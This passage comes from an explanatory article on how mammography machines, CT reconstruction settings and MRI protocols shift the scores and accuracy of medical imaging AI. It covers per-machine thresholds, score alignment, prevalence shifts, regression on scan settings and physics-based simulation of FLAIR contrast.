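| Women flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
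| Cancers flagged at that threshold | 65 of 74 | 19 of 21 | 27 of 35 |

Differences between the women explain little of this. After adjustment for age, breast density, first attendance, family history and earlier breast surgery, the mean score was 6.4 on the Philips machine, against 16.6 on Siemens and 15.8 on GE. The scores were too low, the opposite of the error in Aberdeen, and this would be harder to notice. Recalling nearly half the women overwhelms a clinic, but an AI that flags 5.0% looks normal in a programme where radiologists already discuss 6.3% of cases in a consensus conference. Yet at the common threshold, the AI missed a third of the cancers on the Philips machine.

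Blum and colleagues chose all the thresholds by maximising Youden's index. Replacing the common threshold with one per machine reduced the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, or by about 1,340 women, and raised the number of cancers flagged from 109 to 111. Most of the reduction came from the Siemens machine, where the AI flagged about 1,250 fewer women and missed two more cancers. On the Philips machine, it flagged about 200 more women and caught four more cancers, which raised sensitivity from 65.7% to 77.1%. Double reading had detected 33 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machine, but this comparison favours the readers because most of the cancers counted were ones they had found.

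Blum and colleagues conclude from these results that the AI performs poorly on the Philips machine even with a threshold set for that machine, and that some programmes may have to stop using an AI on certain machines. It's less clear that the AI is worse at separating women with cancer from women without it on Philips. At a threshold of 16, Philips had the lowest sensitivity of the three machines but also the highest specificity, 92.0% against 87.6% on Siemens and 83.1% on GE. Youden's index differed modestly, at 0.69 on Philips, 0.75 on Siemens and 0.74 on GE. A still lower threshold might have caught more of the Philips cancers but also raised more false alarms. With only 35 cancers on Philips, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 60% to 90%.

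The thresholds may also look better than they are, because there were too few cancers to set them on one group of women and test them on another. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) used the usual safeguard of setting and testing a threshold on separate images. For each new dataset, it set the threshold on a random 10% of the labelled eye images, tested it on the other 90%, and repeated the split 200 times.

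Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI was trained on too few Philips images. They also mention that an AI may respond differently to raw and processed images, and that positioning or other technical factors may contribute. The data are insufficient to distinguish between these explanations. The problem is not limited to this product. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cites two studies that examined the question directly, and both found that the calibration of AI risk scores differed between manufacturers' machines.

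Separate thresholds leave another problem unsolved, because radiologists see the score as well as the flag. A score of 28 is typical of a cancer on the Philips machine but falls below the threshold on the other two. A radiologist who reads images from all three could easily dismiss a 28 from the Philips machine. Converting the scores to a common scale would avoid this.

### Matching the scores

Unsupervised Prediction Alignment, which Roschewitz and colleagues published in 2023, is a correction of this kind. It is the method behind the improvement on the Hungarian scanner described earlier, and it is "unsupervised" because it needs no diagnoses. It has three steps:

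1. Collect the AI's scores for a reference group on the old machine and for recent women on the new one. For each score, work out what share of the women in that group scored the same or lower.
2. Pair the scores that have the same share on the two machines, and draw straight lines between neighbouring pairs.
3. Replace every later score from the new machine with its partner on the old scale.

If F is the function that gives the share of women at or below a score, the corrected score is

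s′ = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

In an invented example with five women on each machine, the new machine gives higher scores throughout.

| Share of women at or below the score | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the old machine | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Score on the new machine | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

A new score of 0.60 becomes 0.40. A score of 0.55 is halfway between 0.50 and 0.60, so it becomes 0.30, halfway between 0.20 and 0.40. With a threshold of 0.35, the AI flags two of the five women on the old machine. On the new machine it flags four without the correction and two with it.

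The correction's main advantage is speed. In the mammography tests, 250 examinations from the new machine were enough for good results, and none needed a diagnosis. Aberdeen had to collect 97 cancer cases to set a threshold for its new software. Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software update by sharpening the images from one scanner. They assumed 250 examinations a week and refitted the correction each week on the previous two weeks' examinations. The balance between sensitivity and specificity quickly returned to where they had set it. Each machine has its own correction, so an update to one doesn't affect the others.

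Alignment also brings the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues found that the average gap between the two was 0.13 on the original scanner and 0.29 on a new one. Alignment reduced the gap on the new scanner to 0.14, whereas changing only the threshold would have left it unchanged. *A practical work around for breast density distribution discrepancies between mammographic images* (Wagner, Cockmartin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar approach for software that measures breast density. It matches percentiles between manufacturers so that the share of women classed as having dense breasts depends less on the machine.

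The conversion in St Gallen would have been coarse at the low end. About 66% of the Philips mammograms scored 1, 2, 3 or 4, and alignment can't separate women who share a score.

### Why alignment can't restore a lost ranking

Alignment never changes how the women rank by score, so the AUC stays the same, however low it has fallen.

Suppose one woman in each group of five has cancer. On the old machine she has the highest score, 0.80. The new machine's software blurs the edge of the tumour, and she scores only 0.50. Two healthy women now score above her and two below, so the AUC has dropped from 1 to 0.5. Alignment changes her score from 0.50 to 0.20, but the same two women still score above her, so any threshold that flags her also flags them. At the old threshold of 0.35, the correction causes a missed cancer, because her score was above the threshold before correction, along with those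 of three healthy women, and is below it afterwards.

For flagging, aligning the scores is equivalent to choosing the threshold that flags the same share of women as on the old machine. If St Gallen had aligned its Philips scores with the Siemens ones and used the Siemens threshold, the AI would have flagged about 12.9% of the women on the Philips machine instead of 8.4%. It would have caught at least the same 27 cancers, because lowering the threshold keeps everyone already flagged. How many of the other eight cancers it would have caught depends on how well the AI ranks Philips images, which alignment can't improve.

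In the published *Peer Review File*, an anonymous reviewer of the method objected that a new machine may change the AUC, and that matching outputs cannot then restore sensitivity and specificity. The developers replied that their model's AUC was about 0.89 on all four manufacturers' machines, and that a network's learned ability to separate classes often carries over to new data. The reply is fair for the machines they tested, but it doesn't establish whether the AUC will hold on the next one. A hospital would need diagnoses to find that out.

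*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Gao, Kwon and Ramirez, 2026) gives an idea of how much a new threshold can correct for a new scanner. The team trained AI models to recognise dividing cells in breast cancer tissue, using images from two scanners for training and a third for testing, and repeated this with each scanner as the test. Large models handled images from the unseen scanner better than small ones did. The team also trained a small model to imitate a large one and examined what else it needed to perform as well.

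For the same change of scanner, correcting the threshold closed more of the gap in some networks than in others. In one type of small network, it closed 17% to 27% of the gap with three of the four large models used as teachers. Updating the stored averages that the network uses to normalise its signals closed another 30% to 48%. In a second type, which doesn't store such averages, correcting the threshold alone closed 41% or 46%, depending on the teacher.

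### When the patients change too

Alignment assumes that cancer is about as common in the new group of women as in the reference group. Suppose that 8 of every 1,000 women in a screening programme have cancer, and that the AI flags 50 of the 1,000, including 7 of the 8. A clinic for women with symptoms, where 80 of every 1,000 have cancer, then starts to use the same AI on an identical machine. Without alignment, the AI would flag about 110 of every 1,000 women there and catch 70 of the cancers. Alignment would lower the scores until only 50 women were above the threshold, as if the machine had caused the extra high scores. Even if all 50 had cancer, the AI would miss 30 cancers instead of 10.

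In ordinary screening, there is little danger in alignment cancelling a real rise in disease. If the number of cancers rose from 8 to 10 per 1,000, the AI would flag about two more women per 1,000, and cancelling that increase would do little harm. The danger is greater where the condition is common. In the test by Gao and colleagues, more than a third of the cells were dividing. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right, and is 1 when perfect. Keeping the old share of positive calls, which is what alignment does at a single threshold, raised F1 from 0.725 to 0.760. When they resampled the cells so that 20% or 60% were dividing, the same correction did much worse than a threshold set with labels.

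Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If a hospital knows how common the disease is among its patients, it can resample the reference group to match before aligning the scores. They advise against correcting automatically when the hospital doesn't know why the scores have changed, and suggest waiting a few days so that someone can look for other causes.

In 2025, Roschewitz and colleagues published a procedure for the second situation, which tries to identify the type of shift without diagnoses. It first compares the new cases with a reference set twice, once using the model's outputs and once using image features from a separate network that learned without labels. If either comparison shows a difference, the procedure estimates how common the disease is in the new cases, resamples the reference set to match, and compares the image features again. If the difference has disappeared,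 a change in prevalence explains it. If it remains, the images themselves have changed, and a final comparison of the outputs checks whether prevalence has changed as well.

With 500 images (or 250 mammography examinations), the procedure correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of image shifts. When the researchers changed both the share of women and the prevalence, it correctly identified the combination in 75% of trials. However, the changes tested were large, with pneumonia rising from 4% of cases to 20% or 30% in the chest X-ray data. The mammography task was to classify breast density rather than to detect cancer. In breast screening, 250 examinations contain about two cancers, too few to estimate a change in prevalence reliably.

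A new machine can also distort the prevalence estimate. Gao and colleagues tried three standard methods for estimating prevalence from a model's outputs. On one unseen scanner, where 35% of the cells were dividing, the small network classified only 21% as positive, and the methods gave estimates between 4% and 9% because they treated the new scanner's lower scores as evidence of lower prevalence. Roschewitz and colleagues use a different estimator, but it also uses the model's outputs, so a scanner that lowers all the scores might bias it in the same way. The procedure could then indicate a mixture of shifts when only the scanner had changed.

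Gao and colleagues avoid the estimate by using a second model as the reference. They have a large model that works well on new scanners score some of the same unlabelled images, then shift all the small model's scores by one constant, chosen to make the two models agree as closely as possible. With images from only five cases, this came within 0.005 F1 of a threshold set with labels. When dividing cells made up 20% or 60% of the total, it beat the method of keeping the old share by 0.061 to 0.083. The approach relies on the large model being accurate on the new scanner, which a hospital would have to check.

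Roschewitz and colleagues also point out that their procedure can't distinguish a change of scanner from a change in the kind of people scanned, because both alter the images. In London, it might have shown that the 2023 images differed from those of 2016, but not whether the cause was new machines or a different mix of women. Information stored with the scans, such as the machine model, the software version and the woman's age, could help to separate the two.

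A Swedish simulation called VAIB compared how much a mismatch in the women matters with how much a mismatch in the machines does. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial systems (from Lunit, Vara and Therapixel) on about 46,000 examinations from three regions. They set each system's threshold on a deliberately mismatched group, so that it detected as many cancers there as two radiologists did. They then applied that threshold to the target group and compared the results with those of a correctly set threshold. The ranges cover the three systems, and all changes are relative.

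| Threshold set on | Applied to | Change in cancers detected | Change in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips images | GE images | −13.1% to −32.5% | −39.2% to −78.2% |
| GE images | Philips images | +10.6% to +33.4% | +62.9% to +442% |
| Women aged 40–49 | All ages (40–74) | +19.1% to +36.2% | +129.5% to +232% |
| Women without the densest breasts | All women | +6.2% to +6.8% | +26.9% to +35.1% |

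Setting the threshold on images from the wrong machine had the largest effect in the study, and could multiply false positives more than fivefold. Age also had a large effect. The systems performed worse on younger women, so matching the radiologists' detection rate in that group probably required a lower threshold, which then flagged too many older women. Leaving out women with the densest breasts changed the false-positive rate by about a third but barely affected the AUC. These thresholds came from labelled cases, so the figures don't measure the errors that alignment would make. They do show that a hospital should match the age and breast density of its reference group to its own patients before it corrects for a machine.

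Matching the manufacturer may not be enough to keep performance the same. Two of the three regions used GE machines, but the AUC still differed significantly between those two. Schurz and colleagues think an uneven mix of machine models and software versions probably caused this.

The three systems also reacted very differently to the same images. Moving from GE to Philips with the wrong threshold raised false positives by 62.9% in one and by 436% and 442% in the others, a difference that must come from how each system uses the images. Even the direction of the error depends on the product. In Sweden, thresholds set on GE images were too low for Philips images, while in St Gallen, ProFound's GE threshold of 30 was far too high for Philips. A programme that replaces its AI can't assume that its old corrections for each machine still apply.

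## Head and lung CT: which scan settings go with AI errors

A separate threshold for each mammography machine corrects for everything about that machine, without identifying which setting changed the scores. CT departments often change only one setting, for example by reconstructing thinner slices. To judge such a change in advance, a hospital can regress the AI's errors on the settings of scans it has already read.

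### Several readings of one scan

Suppose that several AI models read the same set of scans, and that experts have established the right answer for each scan. A mixed-effects logistic model of the results is

log-odds(model j is right on scan i) = β₀ + β₁ × thicknessᵢ + β₂ × manufacturerᵢ + γⱼ + uᵢ

Thickness is in millimetres, manufacturer is 1 for one make of scanner and 0 for the other, and γⱼ is the general ability of model j. The random effect uᵢ makes scan i easier or harder than expected from its settings. The analyst assumes these effects are normally distributed with mean 0, and estimates their variance. If β₁ were −0.2, going from 1 mm to 5 mm slices would lower the log-odds by 0.8. A model with a 90% chance of being right on the thin slices would then have an 80% chance on the thick ones.

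The random effect is needed because readings of the same scan are not independent. If a patient moved during the scan, for example, all the models may fail on it. Four models reading 1,177 scans produce 4,708 results. If the correlation between any two models' results on a scan were 0.5, those results would contain as much information about slice thickness as 4,708 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 1,880, independent ones. An ordinary logistic regression would treat all 4,708 as independent, and the true standard error of β₁ would be about 1.6 times its estimate.

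The same problem arises when one patient has several scans or one hospital contributes many patients. *Prediction models for clustered data* (Bouwmeester, Twisk and colleagues, 2013) notes that statisticians consider standard regression inappropriate for such data. A model can include a random effect for each kind of group. *Screening for data clustering in multicenter studies*, for example, includes one for each physician, because average measurements may differ systematically between physicians.

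Generalised estimating equations (GEE), a common alternative, estimate how accuracy changes on average across all scans. They adjust the margins of error for correlated results without modelling how hard each scan is. *Visceral adipose tissue volume effect in Crohn's disease* used GEE because several readers had judged the same patients, much as several AI models may read the same scan.

The two methods give different numbers. *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* explains that the average effect from GEE is smaller than the effect within a single group whenever groups differ. Suppose half of all scans are easy and half are hard, and thin slices triple the odds of a right answer on every scan. Accuracy rises from 90% to 96% on the easy scans and from 25% to 50% on the hard ones. Across all scans, it rises from 57.5% to 73%, which only doubles the odds.

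### Head CT: four models, five institutions

*Impact of Imaging Acquisition and Protocol Variability on Artificial Intelligence Model Performance* (Zhu, Ozkara and colleagues, 2026) applied GEE to the results of a 2019 competition run by the American Society of Functional Neuroradiology. Four teams had built models to read head CTs, and the analysis covers 1,177 scans from five institutions. The models had to detect acute ischaemic stroke (a blocked artery), intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) and mass effect (brain tissue pushed out of place), and assess whether the brain looked normal for the patient's age. The table shows which variables had a statistically significant association with accuracy.

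| Task | Manufacturer | Slice thickness | Scan mode | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | yes | yes, thinner was better | no | yes |
| Ischaemic stroke | yes | no | no | yes |
| Mass effect | no | yes, thinner was better | no | yes |
| Normal for age | no | no | no | yes |

Scan mode in head CT usually means whether the table moves continuously or stops for each slice. It made no significant difference to any task.

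Twelve of these tests concern the scanner or its settings, and four of them were significant. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 0.6 significant results on average, so it is unlikely to explain all four, though it could explain any one of them. The negative results are weaker evidence, because 1,177 scans may be too few to detect a small effect.

The results for slice thickness make physical sense. If a flat layer of blood 1 mm deep measures 60 Hounsfield units and the brain tissue around it measures 35, a 1 mm slice through the blood gives 60. A 5 mm slice averages the blood with 4 mm of brain and gives (60 + 4 × 35) / 5 = 40, which is much harder to notice. An early stroke darkens a larger region by a few units, so averaging loses little of the signal and reduces noise. In *Validation of two automated ASPECTS software on non-contrast computed tomography scans*, 5 mm was the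 best thickness for two programs that score early stroke damage. A hospital that switched to thin slices to help its haemorrhage AI might therefore make its stroke software worse.

The results for manufacturer are harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues planned to include the source of each scan but dropped it because it was collinear with manufacturer, meaning that one variable largely determined the other. Suppose hospital A has only Siemens scanners and hospital B only GE ones, and the log-odds of a correct answer are 0.8 lower at B. A regression would fit the data equally well if it attributed −0.8 to GE and nothing to hospital B, nothing to GE and −0.8 to hospital B, or −2 to GE and +1.2 to hospital B.

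Dropping the hospital from the formula makes the calculation possible, but the coefficient for manufacturer then includes whatever else differs between the hospitals. Hospital B might fix its errors with a new scanner or a new threshold if GE images cause them, but a new scanner wouldn't help if its patients are harder to diagnose. Separating the two explanations requires hospitals that use both makes, or one that changes its machines on different dates, as Aberdeen did with its software.

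Settings can be confounded with one another in the same way. *RIQE* (2026), which develops an automatic quality score for CT images, used a collection that lacked some combinations of body part, kernel and slice thickness. The paper therefore does not attribute any difference between groups of scans to a single factor.

The head CT results also call for caution because the models were poor. In the competition, their AUCs for detecting the abnormalities ranged from 0.49 to 0.59, little better than guessing. Such a model's accuracy can depend mostly on how common the disease is. Suppose a model calls every scan free of bleeding. It is right 95% of the time at a hospital where 5% of patients have a bleed, and 70% of the time at a trauma centre where 30% do. If the two hospitals use scanners from different manufacturers, manufacturer will appear to have a strong effect on accuracy, even though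 the model's answer doesn't depend on the image. Separate regressions for patients with and without the disease avoid this error.

The choice of AI model had the most consistent influence in the analysis, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that training data, architecture and preprocessing are important. This limits how far the other coefficients apply to any one product. A formula like the one above has a single β₁, so it assumes that thicker slices harm every model equally in log-odds. In the Swedish simulation, however, three mammography products reacted very differently to the same change of manufacturer. An interaction term, such as thickness × model, would let the effect of thickness differ between models. The Crohn's disease study used an interaction term to test whether the effect of body fat on readers depended on the level of X-ray exposure.

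### Lung CT: limits on current, pitch and slice thickness

Gil, Sanchez and Sanchez (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Radiomic AI Models to Acquisition Parameters?*, turned such associations into limits on scan settings that a hospital could apply. They ran several AI models that diagnose lung cancer from CT and used a mixed-effects analysis with a random effect for each patient. They chose the limits using scans they had collected themselves, then tested the limits on a public database. Both sets of scans came from several centres.

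The recommended settings are a tube current of at least 200 milliamperes (mA), a spiral pitch of at most 1.5 and slices no thicker than 1.25 mm. Pitch is the distance the table moves during one rotation of the X-ray tube, divided by the width of the beam, so a higher pitch spreads the same radiation over more of the body.

| | Low-quality scans | High-quality scans |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.10 |
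| Specificity | 0.47 ± 0.10 | 0.79 ± 0.13 |

False alarms fall from 53 to 21 per 100 people without cancer. The improvement in sensitivity is less certain, because the two ranges are wide and overlap (0.75–0.83 and 0.80–1.00), while the ranges for specificity don't overlap.

Sensitivity and specificity were both higher on the higher-quality scans, so the models must have separated cancers from other cases better. Changing the threshold on the low-quality scans could not have produced the same results. In the mammography cases, by contrast, much of the drop in performance came from shifted scores.

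Doctors may have ordered the better settings for lumps they already suspected, which may be larger and easier to classify, so the settings may not be the whole explanation. A random effect for each patient accounts for repeated scans but does not remove this bias. The comparison also applies all three limits together, so it can't show which of them matters. Screening programmes deliberately use low doses, so a minimum of 200 mA could exclude many of their scans, although Gil and colleagues say the configuration balances diagnostic quality and low dose.

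Comparisons that keep more of the scan constant have found that slice thickness has little effect. *Significance of Image Reconstruction Parameters for Future Lung Cancer Risk Prediction* tested Sybil, an open model that predicts future lung cancer from one low-dose CT, on pairs of image series matched on voltage, exposure and other settings. In 1,288 pairs, the AUC for cancer within a year was 0.98 with 2 mm slices and 0.99 with 5 mm slices. Changing only the reconstruction filter (the kernel) also made no significant difference.

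In one of several comparisons, Sybil's predictions for years 2 to 4 were better with a lung filter and 2 mm slices than with a bone filter and 2.5 mm slices (p = 0.03). Half a millimetre is a small change, so the filter seems the likelier cause, unless the result is due to chance. Scan settings may also affect Sybil less than they affect other models. Its developers took the test scans from the same national screening trial that they had used for its internal validation, so the model had probably learned from a similar mix of filters and thicknesses.

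*CT Kernels Determine AI Accuracy in Lung Cancer Screening*, a trade-press summary, describes a screening programme in Tianjin in which researchers reconstructed scans of 300 participants in several ways. Changing the kernel affected the AI's sensitivity, while a modest change in slice thickness and spacing made little difference. These results don't refute the 1.25 mm limit, which came from other models, but they are a reason for a hospital to test the limit on its own AI before accepting the extra storage, noise or dose.

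A regression can also miss an effect because it measures the wrong kind of error. In *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, Soliman (2026) ran a nodule detector on CT scans reconstructed from the same raw data with both a soft and a sharp kernel. The detector's confidence did not differ significantly across 155 nodules (p = 0.22). Its diameter measurements changed by 0.27 mm on average, and eight nodules crossed the 6 mm or 8 mm thresholds at which guidelines change the recommended follow-up. In a larger sample, 12% of nodules between 6 and 10 mm crossed a threshold. A regression whose outcome is whether the detector found the nodule would give the kernel a coefficient near zero, even though the kernel would change the recommended follow-up for some patients.

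### X-ray exposure in mammography

Human readers can serve as a control for case difficulty. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) is the source of the specificity figures mentioned in connection with Aberdeen. It covers 28,278 examinations of 22,626 women, of whom 4,913 had more than one, and 324 of the examinations led to a cancer diagnosis within a year. The AI was an ensemble of the 11 best models from a public competition. The researchers used generalized estimating equations (GEE) to model sensitivity and specificity separately as functions of seven acquisition parameters, adjusting for several clinical factors.

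The AI's specificity fell by 4.5 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in X-ray exposure. Its baseline specificity was 76.9%, according to AuntMinnie. Among 1,000 women without cancer, an increase of one standard deviation would therefore raise its false alarms from 231 to about 276. The radiologists' specificity was 88.7%, or 113 false alarms per 1,000, and did not change significantly with exposure (p = 0.44). Higher tube voltage was associated with slightly higher specificity for both the AI and the radiologists.

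It's surprising that more X-ray exposure would make the AI perform worse, since it normally reduces noise. One possible explanation is that mammography machines automatically use more exposure for thick or dense breasts, so exposure may partly reflect breast type. The radiologists' steady results make it less likely that these women were harder for everyone to diagnose, but they could still have been harder for the AI. If so, raising the exposure for the same woman would not cause the predicted false alarms.

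*Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* had a different result when it compared lower-dose and higher-dose examinations for Transpara, a commercial mammography AI. The AUC was 0.92 at lower doses and 0.93 at higher doses on Siemens machines, and 0.85 and 0.96 on Hologic machines. The paper describes neither difference as significant, although its confidence interval for the Hologic difference (0.003 to 0.23) excludes zero. Both studies can be right, because they tested different products and used different measures. Extra exposure that raised all the scores would reduce specificity at a fixed threshold without lowering the AUC.

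### Two models on the same images

The 2024 scanner experiment by Guo and colleagues offers a way to separate the effect of the scanner from differences between patients. For most datasets, they trained two models, either one on each manufacturer's images or one on a single manufacturer's images and the other on all other manufacturers' images. They tested both models on both groups of images and repeated everything with ten random seeds. The performance drops they report compare one model on two groups of patients, so each drop includes any difference in difficulty between the groups. This table instead uses their AUCs to compare two models on the same test images.

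| Test images | Model trained on that group | Model trained on the other group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, Siemens | 0.791 | 0.657 | −0.134 |
| Prostate MRI, other makes | 0.692 | 0.505 | −0.187 |
| Breast MRI, GE | 0.836 | 0.796 | −0.040 |
| Breast MRI, Siemens | 0.791 | 0.764 | −0.027 |
| Chest X-ray, manufacturer 3 | 0.898 | 0.801 | −0.097 |
| Chest X-ray, manufacturer 5 | 0.917 | 0.880 | −0.037 |
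| Lung nodule CT, GE | 0.932 | 0.895 | −0.037 |
| Lung nodule CT, other makes | 0.943 | 0.900 | −0.043 |

The prostate model trained on Siemens images scored 0.286 lower on images from other makes of scanner, but even a model trained on those makes scored only 0.692 on them. About 0.10 of the drop therefore comes from harder images and about 0.19 from unfamiliar scanners. The breast MRI model trained on Siemens images scored slightly higher on GE images than on its own (0.796 against 0.791), but a model trained on GE images scored 0.836 on them, which suggests that the unfamiliar scanners still lowered the Siemens model's score by about 0.04. These splits are approximate because the two models in each pair also had different numbers of training scans, and the breast MRI differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

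In a regression like Zhu and colleagues', the coefficient for manufacturer combines the effects of how difficult the patients' cases are and how unfamiliar the images are to the model. This may be one reason manufacturer was significant in two head CT tasks but mattered so little for CT in Guo's experiment. The studies also used different measures (accuracy in one, AUC in the other), and none of Guo's CT tasks involved the brain.

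### Predicting the drop in 100 published studies

*Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026), a preprint, uses regression to try to predict how much a model's performance will drop at a new site from published facts about the model. It covers 100 studies of eye photographs, chest X-rays and CT. Each study reported one AUC from internal testing and another from outside data, and the median drop was about 0.09. The researchers recorded 13 facts about each study, including training set size, network type and whether the training data came from several centres. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the drop from these facts. In each of ten rounds, they fitted it to nine tenths of the studies and tested it on the rest.

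They measured success by the explained variance,

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean drop)

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for predicting the average drop for every study. With all 13 facts, R² was −0.6053, so the squared errors were about 1.6 times as large as those from predicting the average. With only three facts, R² was −0.34, and it fell each time the researchers added more.

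To see which features were consistently selected as predictors, they drew 1,000 random resamples of the 100 studies and repeated the feature selection in each. Data augmentation, which means altering training images at random to add variety, was selected in about 65% of resamples, the balance between classes in 23%, the type of network in 15% and multicentre training in 13%. A feature can be selected often without predicting much, as the negative R² shows. The augmentation result also depends on comparing 79 studies that described some form of it with only 21 that didn't, and those 21 may have used it without mentioning it. Guo and colleagues found that one simple form, adding random noise to the training images, didn't help on other manufacturers' scanners.

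The preprint attributes the failure to poor reporting. That may be right, but 100 studies are few for a random forest with 13 inputs, and the measured drops contain sampling error, so the features could be more informative than they appear. The search also returned exactly 100 records, all of which qualified, which is odd. The preprint's main limitation for this section is that none of the 13 features is a scan setting. The closest is a label for the type of shift, which has "scanner" as an option. The preprint suggests that varied slice thicknesses and kernels explain why drops in CT ranged so widely, from −0.05 to +0.21, but it has no data on either. Its negative result is therefore not evidence against regressions that use the settings themselves.

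### Settings that are missing from the data

A regression on data that include 1 mm and 5 mm slices can give a reasonable estimate for 3 mm if the effect is gradual and the hospital's AI and patients resemble those in the data. An estimate for 10 mm depends on the same straight line continuing beyond the observed range. Encouragingly, Gil and colleagues' limits worked on a database they had not used to set them. This shows that an association can carry over to new centres, though within the range of settings that those centres used.

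A new manufacturer or software version has no coefficient. A mixed-effects model can still express the uncertainty by treating manufacturers as a random sample. Suppose an AI is right 88% of the time on scanners from a typical manufacturer, which is a log-odds of 2, and the standard deviation between manufacturers is 1 in log-odds. The 95% range for an unseen manufacturer then runs from a log-odds of about 0 to about 4, or from 51% to 98% accuracy. That range is too wide to be useful, and with only four or five manufacturers in the data, even the standard deviation is little more than a guess.

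Even familiar scan settings may not be enough to predict AI errors for individual patients. *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity* (2026) examines nodules about as small as the distance between slices. Such a nodule may fall in the middle of one slice or straddle two, and nobody can tell which from the protocol. For nodules of 3 to 6 mm at a slice interval of 5 mm, expected sensitivity averaged 71.6% but ranged from about 62% to 80% depending on the nodule's position. The AI's confidence scores did not reflect this difference.

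A hospital can't always tell from the scan header that a setting is new. Soliman compared two methods of reconstructing scans of a phantom, and the header listed the kernel as "STANDARD" for both, so a regression on that field would treat them as identical. But four pixel measurements of noise, sharpness and fine texture distinguished the reconstructions with an AUC of 0.995.

The regression could use measurements like these instead of the names of settings. A hospital can measure noise and sharpness on a new scanner's first images, but the scanner's name can't help predict errors until enough have been recorded on that scanner. Soliman also found that going from a soft to a sharp kernel changed the detector's internal signals in nearly the same direction on scanners from GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba. A classifier trained to recognise sharp kernels on three of these makes had an AUC of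 0.94 to 0.98 on the fourth. Kernel effects may therefore be partly predictable on an unfamiliar make, but Soliman did not test whether the resulting errors are also similar in size across makes.

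## Brain MRI and lung CT: simulating scanner settings before rollout

A regression on past scans has no coefficient for a setting that nobody has used yet. But if a formula from physics describes how the setting changes the image, a tester can calculate how existing scans would have looked under it and run the AI on the results. The anatomy and the correct answers stay the same, so any change in performance comes from the simulated setting. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (2024), a review, recommends physics-based simulation for this kind of test because it can regenerate the same example at a different radiation dose, while similar real patients may be impossible to find. It also warns that test images have to meet a stricter standard than training images, because errors in them directly affect the performance estimate.

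### How FLAIR timings set the contrast

FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) is an MRI sequence that darkens the fluid in and around the brain. Doctors use it to look for multiple sclerosis (MS) lesions, many of which lie next to fluid-filled spaces and would be hard to see if the fluid were bright.

Each cycle begins with a radio pulse that turns the tissue's magnetisation upside down. The magnetisation then recovers, passing through zero on the way, at a speed that depends on T1. After a delay called the inversion time (TI), a further pulse produces the signal. A well-chosen TI puts this pulse at the moment when the fluid passes through zero. With TE and TR standing for the echo and repetition times, as in the spin echo, the signal is approximately

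S ∝ (1 − 2e^(−TI/T1) + e^(−TR/T1)) × e^(−TE/T2)

With a TI of 2500 milliseconds, a TR of 9000 and an assumed T1 of 4300 for the fluid, the expression in brackets is 0.005, and the fluid is almost black. Shortening TI to 2200 changes the value to −0.08. Scanners normally display the size of the signal without its sign, so the fluid would appear faint grey.

The next example uses the same TI and TR, with assumed values for white matter and for a lesion. All times are in milliseconds.

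| | White matter | Lesion |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 850 | 1300 |
| T2 | 70 | 150 |
| Expression in brackets | 0.894 | 0.709 |
| Signal at TE 100 | 0.214 | 0.364 |
| Signal at TE 140 | 0.121 | 0.279 |

Raising TE from 100 to 140 cuts the white matter signal by 44% but the lesion signal by only 23%, so the lesion goes from 1.7 to 2.3 times as bright as the surrounding white matter. TI has a weaker effect: at a TE of 100, raising TI from 2200 to 2900 increases this ratio from 1.6 to 1.8.

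### Forty-nine protocols from one set of scans

*Simulation of acquisition shifts in T2 weighted fluid-attenuated inversion recovery* (Posselt, Avci and colleagues, 2024) used this formula to test how two networks that outline MS lesions would perform at other values of TE and TI. The simulations started from real FLAIR scans of 20 patients, made on a 1.5-tesla Philips machine in Ljubljana with a TE of 140 and a TI of 2800.

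The formula can't be applied to a finished image directly, because T1 and T2 are unknown and many voxels contain more than one tissue. Posselt and colleagues therefore modelled each voxel as

S = κ × (sum over tissues of [share of the voxel × signal from the formula] + texture)

They estimated the tissue shares using a second, T1-weighted scan of the same patient. They then fitted T1 and T2 so that the formula reproduced the contrast between tissues in the real image. Comparing one tissue with another cancels the unknown scaling factor κ, so they could fit T1 and T2 first and calculate κ afterwards. The texture term contained whatever the tissue signals did not account for, including noise, artefacts and unevenness of the magnetic field. To simulate a new protocol, they recalculated the tissue signals and kept everything else the same. They used seven values of TE and seven of TI, covering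 the range they had found in the literature and in real protocols, which gave 49 versions of every scan.

To check the simulation, the researchers scanned ten healthy volunteers on a 3-tesla Siemens machine using five protocols. From the scan with middle settings (TE 112, TI 2500), they simulated the four with extreme settings and compared the results with the real images. Average brightness was off by 7% to 9% in grey matter, 12% to 19% in white matter and 22% to 75% in cerebrospinal fluid, where the signal is so low that small errors become large percentages.

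Posselt and colleagues attribute the white matter error mostly to inaccurate estimates of T1 and T2. Their method estimated the T2 of white matter at 69 milliseconds, while the real scans gave 94. This underestimate makes white matter 14% too dark in the formula at a TE of 150 and 11% too bright at 84, which accounts for most of the deviation. If the patient simulations have the same error, they exaggerate how much white matter's brightness changes with TE. The volunteers also had no lesions, so the check did not test lesion brightness, on which the networks' results depend.

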